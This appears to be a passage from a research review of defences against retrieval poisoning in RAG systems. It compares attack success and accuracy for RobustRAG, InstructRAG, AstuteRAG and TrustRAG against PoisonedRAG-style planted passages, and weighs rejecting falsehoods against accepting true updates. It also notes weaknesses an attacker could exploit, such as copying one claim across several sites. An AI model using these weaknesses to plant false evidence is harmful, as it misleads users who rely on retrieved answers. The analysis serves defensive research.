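On average, the five attacks in the study succeeded about 77% of the time with the request for a short answer and about 27% with the two checking instructions. Dai and colleagues give these averages as 82.3% and 22.3%, which don't match their detailed results. So these models can often recognise a false passage using only what they learned in training, but they do it far more reliably when the operator asks them to.

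The prompts that instruct the model to check also leave out the request for a short answer, so some of the improvement may come from giving the model more room to answer. None of the five attacks relied on update or denial framing, so the results don't show whether the same instructions would work as well against a false correction.

The instruction to use real-world knowledge also has an obvious drawback, which is that it could make a model reject news.

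### What resistance can cost

The attack success rate doesn't measure this drawback. A system that refuses to answer any question has an attack success rate of zero. *PRA-RAG* (2026) and Zhou and colleagues therefore both define a defender's goal as

minimise ASR, subject to ACC ≥ θ,

where ACC is the share of questions the system answers correctly and θ is the lowest accuracy the operator will accept.

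Zhurekbay and colleagues report only the attack success rate for the defences. They chose questions that the undefended system answered correctly before the attack, so they could have counted how many the system still answered correctly with each defence. Without that count, we can't tell from AstuteRAG's 6% attack success rate on GPT-5.2 whether the model answered correctly, declined to answer or made some other mistake when the attack failed.

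Zhou and colleagues do report accuracy. Their results for GPT-4o, averaged over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, are below. The last two columns are for a single PoisonedRAG passage:

| Defence | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Gave the target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 58% | 37% |
| RobustRAG | 52% | 47% | 26% |
| InstructRAG | 82% | 48% | 46% |
| AstuteRAG | 82% | 79% | 14% |
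| TrustRAG | 86% | 84% | 6% |

RobustRAG's voting reduced attack success here, but it also reduced accuracy so much that the undefended system gave more correct answers even under attack. Measuring only attack success would therefore make RobustRAG look like an improvement. On Natural Questions, voting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 76% to 45% when there was no attack.

Xiang and colleagues found a much smaller loss of accuracy. With Llama 2 7B and ten passages from Google, keyword voting lowered accuracy on Natural Questions only from 57% to 56%. They also found that accuracy improved as they retrieved more passages, up to about ten. Zhou and colleagues appear to have used only five, which may partly explain their worse results, since fewer passages mean fewer useful votes.

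TrustRAG and AstuteRAG did better, but these datasets suit them. GPT-4o answered 73% of the questions correctly without any documents, so a defence that consults memory will usually find the right answer there. The results don't show how well these defences would work if the model's memory were out of date.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on whether a defence can accept corrections. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 1,000 questions from four datasets, with and without ten passages from Google for each. For 19.2% of the questions, the two answers conflicted and one was right. The answer given with the passages was the right one in 52.6% of these conflicts, so always trusting the model's memory would have been wrong slightly more often than right. AstuteRAG chose the right answer in about 80% of the conflicts.

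In one example, a model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. It remembered Zachary Levi, and one retrieved passage seemed to agree, but four other passages named Jason Lee. AstuteRAG gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, and so corrected the model's mistake. However, no attacker was involved, and the fact hadn't changed.

The gains are smaller in a test that uses real web pages with conflicting answers. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48% without a defence, 54% with InstructRAG and 50% with AstuteRAG. None of these differences is conclusive with 100 questions, but neither defence noticeably reduced accuracy.

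### Accepting facts newer than the model

RealtimeQA tests more directly whether a system accepts new information. Llama 2 7B answered only 2% of its news questions correctly without retrieval, 61% with ten retrieved passages, and 64% when keyword voting was added. When Xiang and colleagues replaced one of the ten passages with a PoisonedRAG passage, accuracy fell to 9% without keyword voting but stayed at 64% with it. The system with keyword voting gave the attacker's target answer to 11% of the questions.

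A defence can resist falsehoods and still let a model accept new information. Voting can do this because it doesn't require the passages to agree with the model's memory. Claude Opus's results in *ClashEval* also suggest that resisting false corrections needn't make a model reject true ones.

But the model could answer only 2% of the questions, so the news contradicted few correct memories, and the model may have had no prior answer to most of the questions. A true update is harder to accept when it replaces a firmly held answer. The attack in this test was also close to a bare assertion rather than a false update.

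Voting has a different weakness. It favours the answer that most passages give. Just after the 2026 World Cup final, a search might return one report of Spain's victory and four older pages that name Argentina as champions. Voting would then reject the true update for the same reason it rejects a poisoned passage. Once the news has spread, TrustRAG's first stage could have the opposite problem, because many sites publish nearly identical versions of the same agency report, and these might look like a coordinated attack.

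To measure the trade-off, researchers would need to show a model true and false updates written in the same way and record how often it accepts each. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system receives 90 true updates and 10 false ones. Without a defence, it accepts 90% of both kinds, so it accepts 81 true updates and rejects 1 false one, handling 82 of the 100 correctly. A defence then lowers the attack success rate, the share of false updates accepted, from 90% to 10%, but it also lowers acceptance of true updates to 50%. The system now handles only 54 correctly. An operator might still want that defence for medical advice, where one planted falsehood could do more harm than several outdated answers, but probably not for sports results.

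### Checking dates, sources and independence

Checking dates could fix the problem with voting. A 2024 page that names Argentina as world champions isn't evidence against a report that Spain won in 2026. If a passage claims that an answer has changed, the system could count only the votes of pages published after the supposed change, so older pages would no longer outvote the report of Spain's victory. A claim that the iPhone SE's release date was always April 2015 doesn't describe a change in the world, so the system could still count the votes of every page about the phone.

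This works only if the dates are reliable. Xiang and colleagues don't use timestamps in their defence because attackers can manipulate them. The date when the operator's own software first found a page is harder to fake than a date in the text, but it shows only when the page appeared, not whether its claim is true.

Checking the source means finding out who published a claim, not which authority it cites. For example, the operator could require that a change of company head appear on the company's own site before the system accepts it. Labelling sources for the model may not achieve much alone. When Wang and colleagues removed the labels that distinguish memory from retrieved passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy with AstuteRAG fell only from 59.2% to 58.6%. But those labels didn't identify the publishers, so this result doesn't test whether checking publishers helps.

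Independent confirmation would help most against an attacker who can plant only one passage. In the earlier example about a company's head, one passage multiplied the odds of a change by 20, which raised its probability from 5% to 51%. A second, independent passage of the same quality would raise it to about 95%. For a fixed fact with odds of 99 to 1 against the new answer, two such passages would raise the probability of that answer to only 80%, and three would raise it to 99%. An operator who wanted to be at least 90% sure would therefore need two independent sources for the plausible change and three for the fixed fact.

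A system can't verify a correction just by counting the passages that support it, because one attacker can publish the same claim on several sites. Training can make a model less sensitive to exact copies, but the system would still need to check whether the sites share an owner or took the claim from the same source. For the false episode count of *Chicago Fire*, the network's own episode list would be better evidence than any number of pages repeating the story about the two-part finale.
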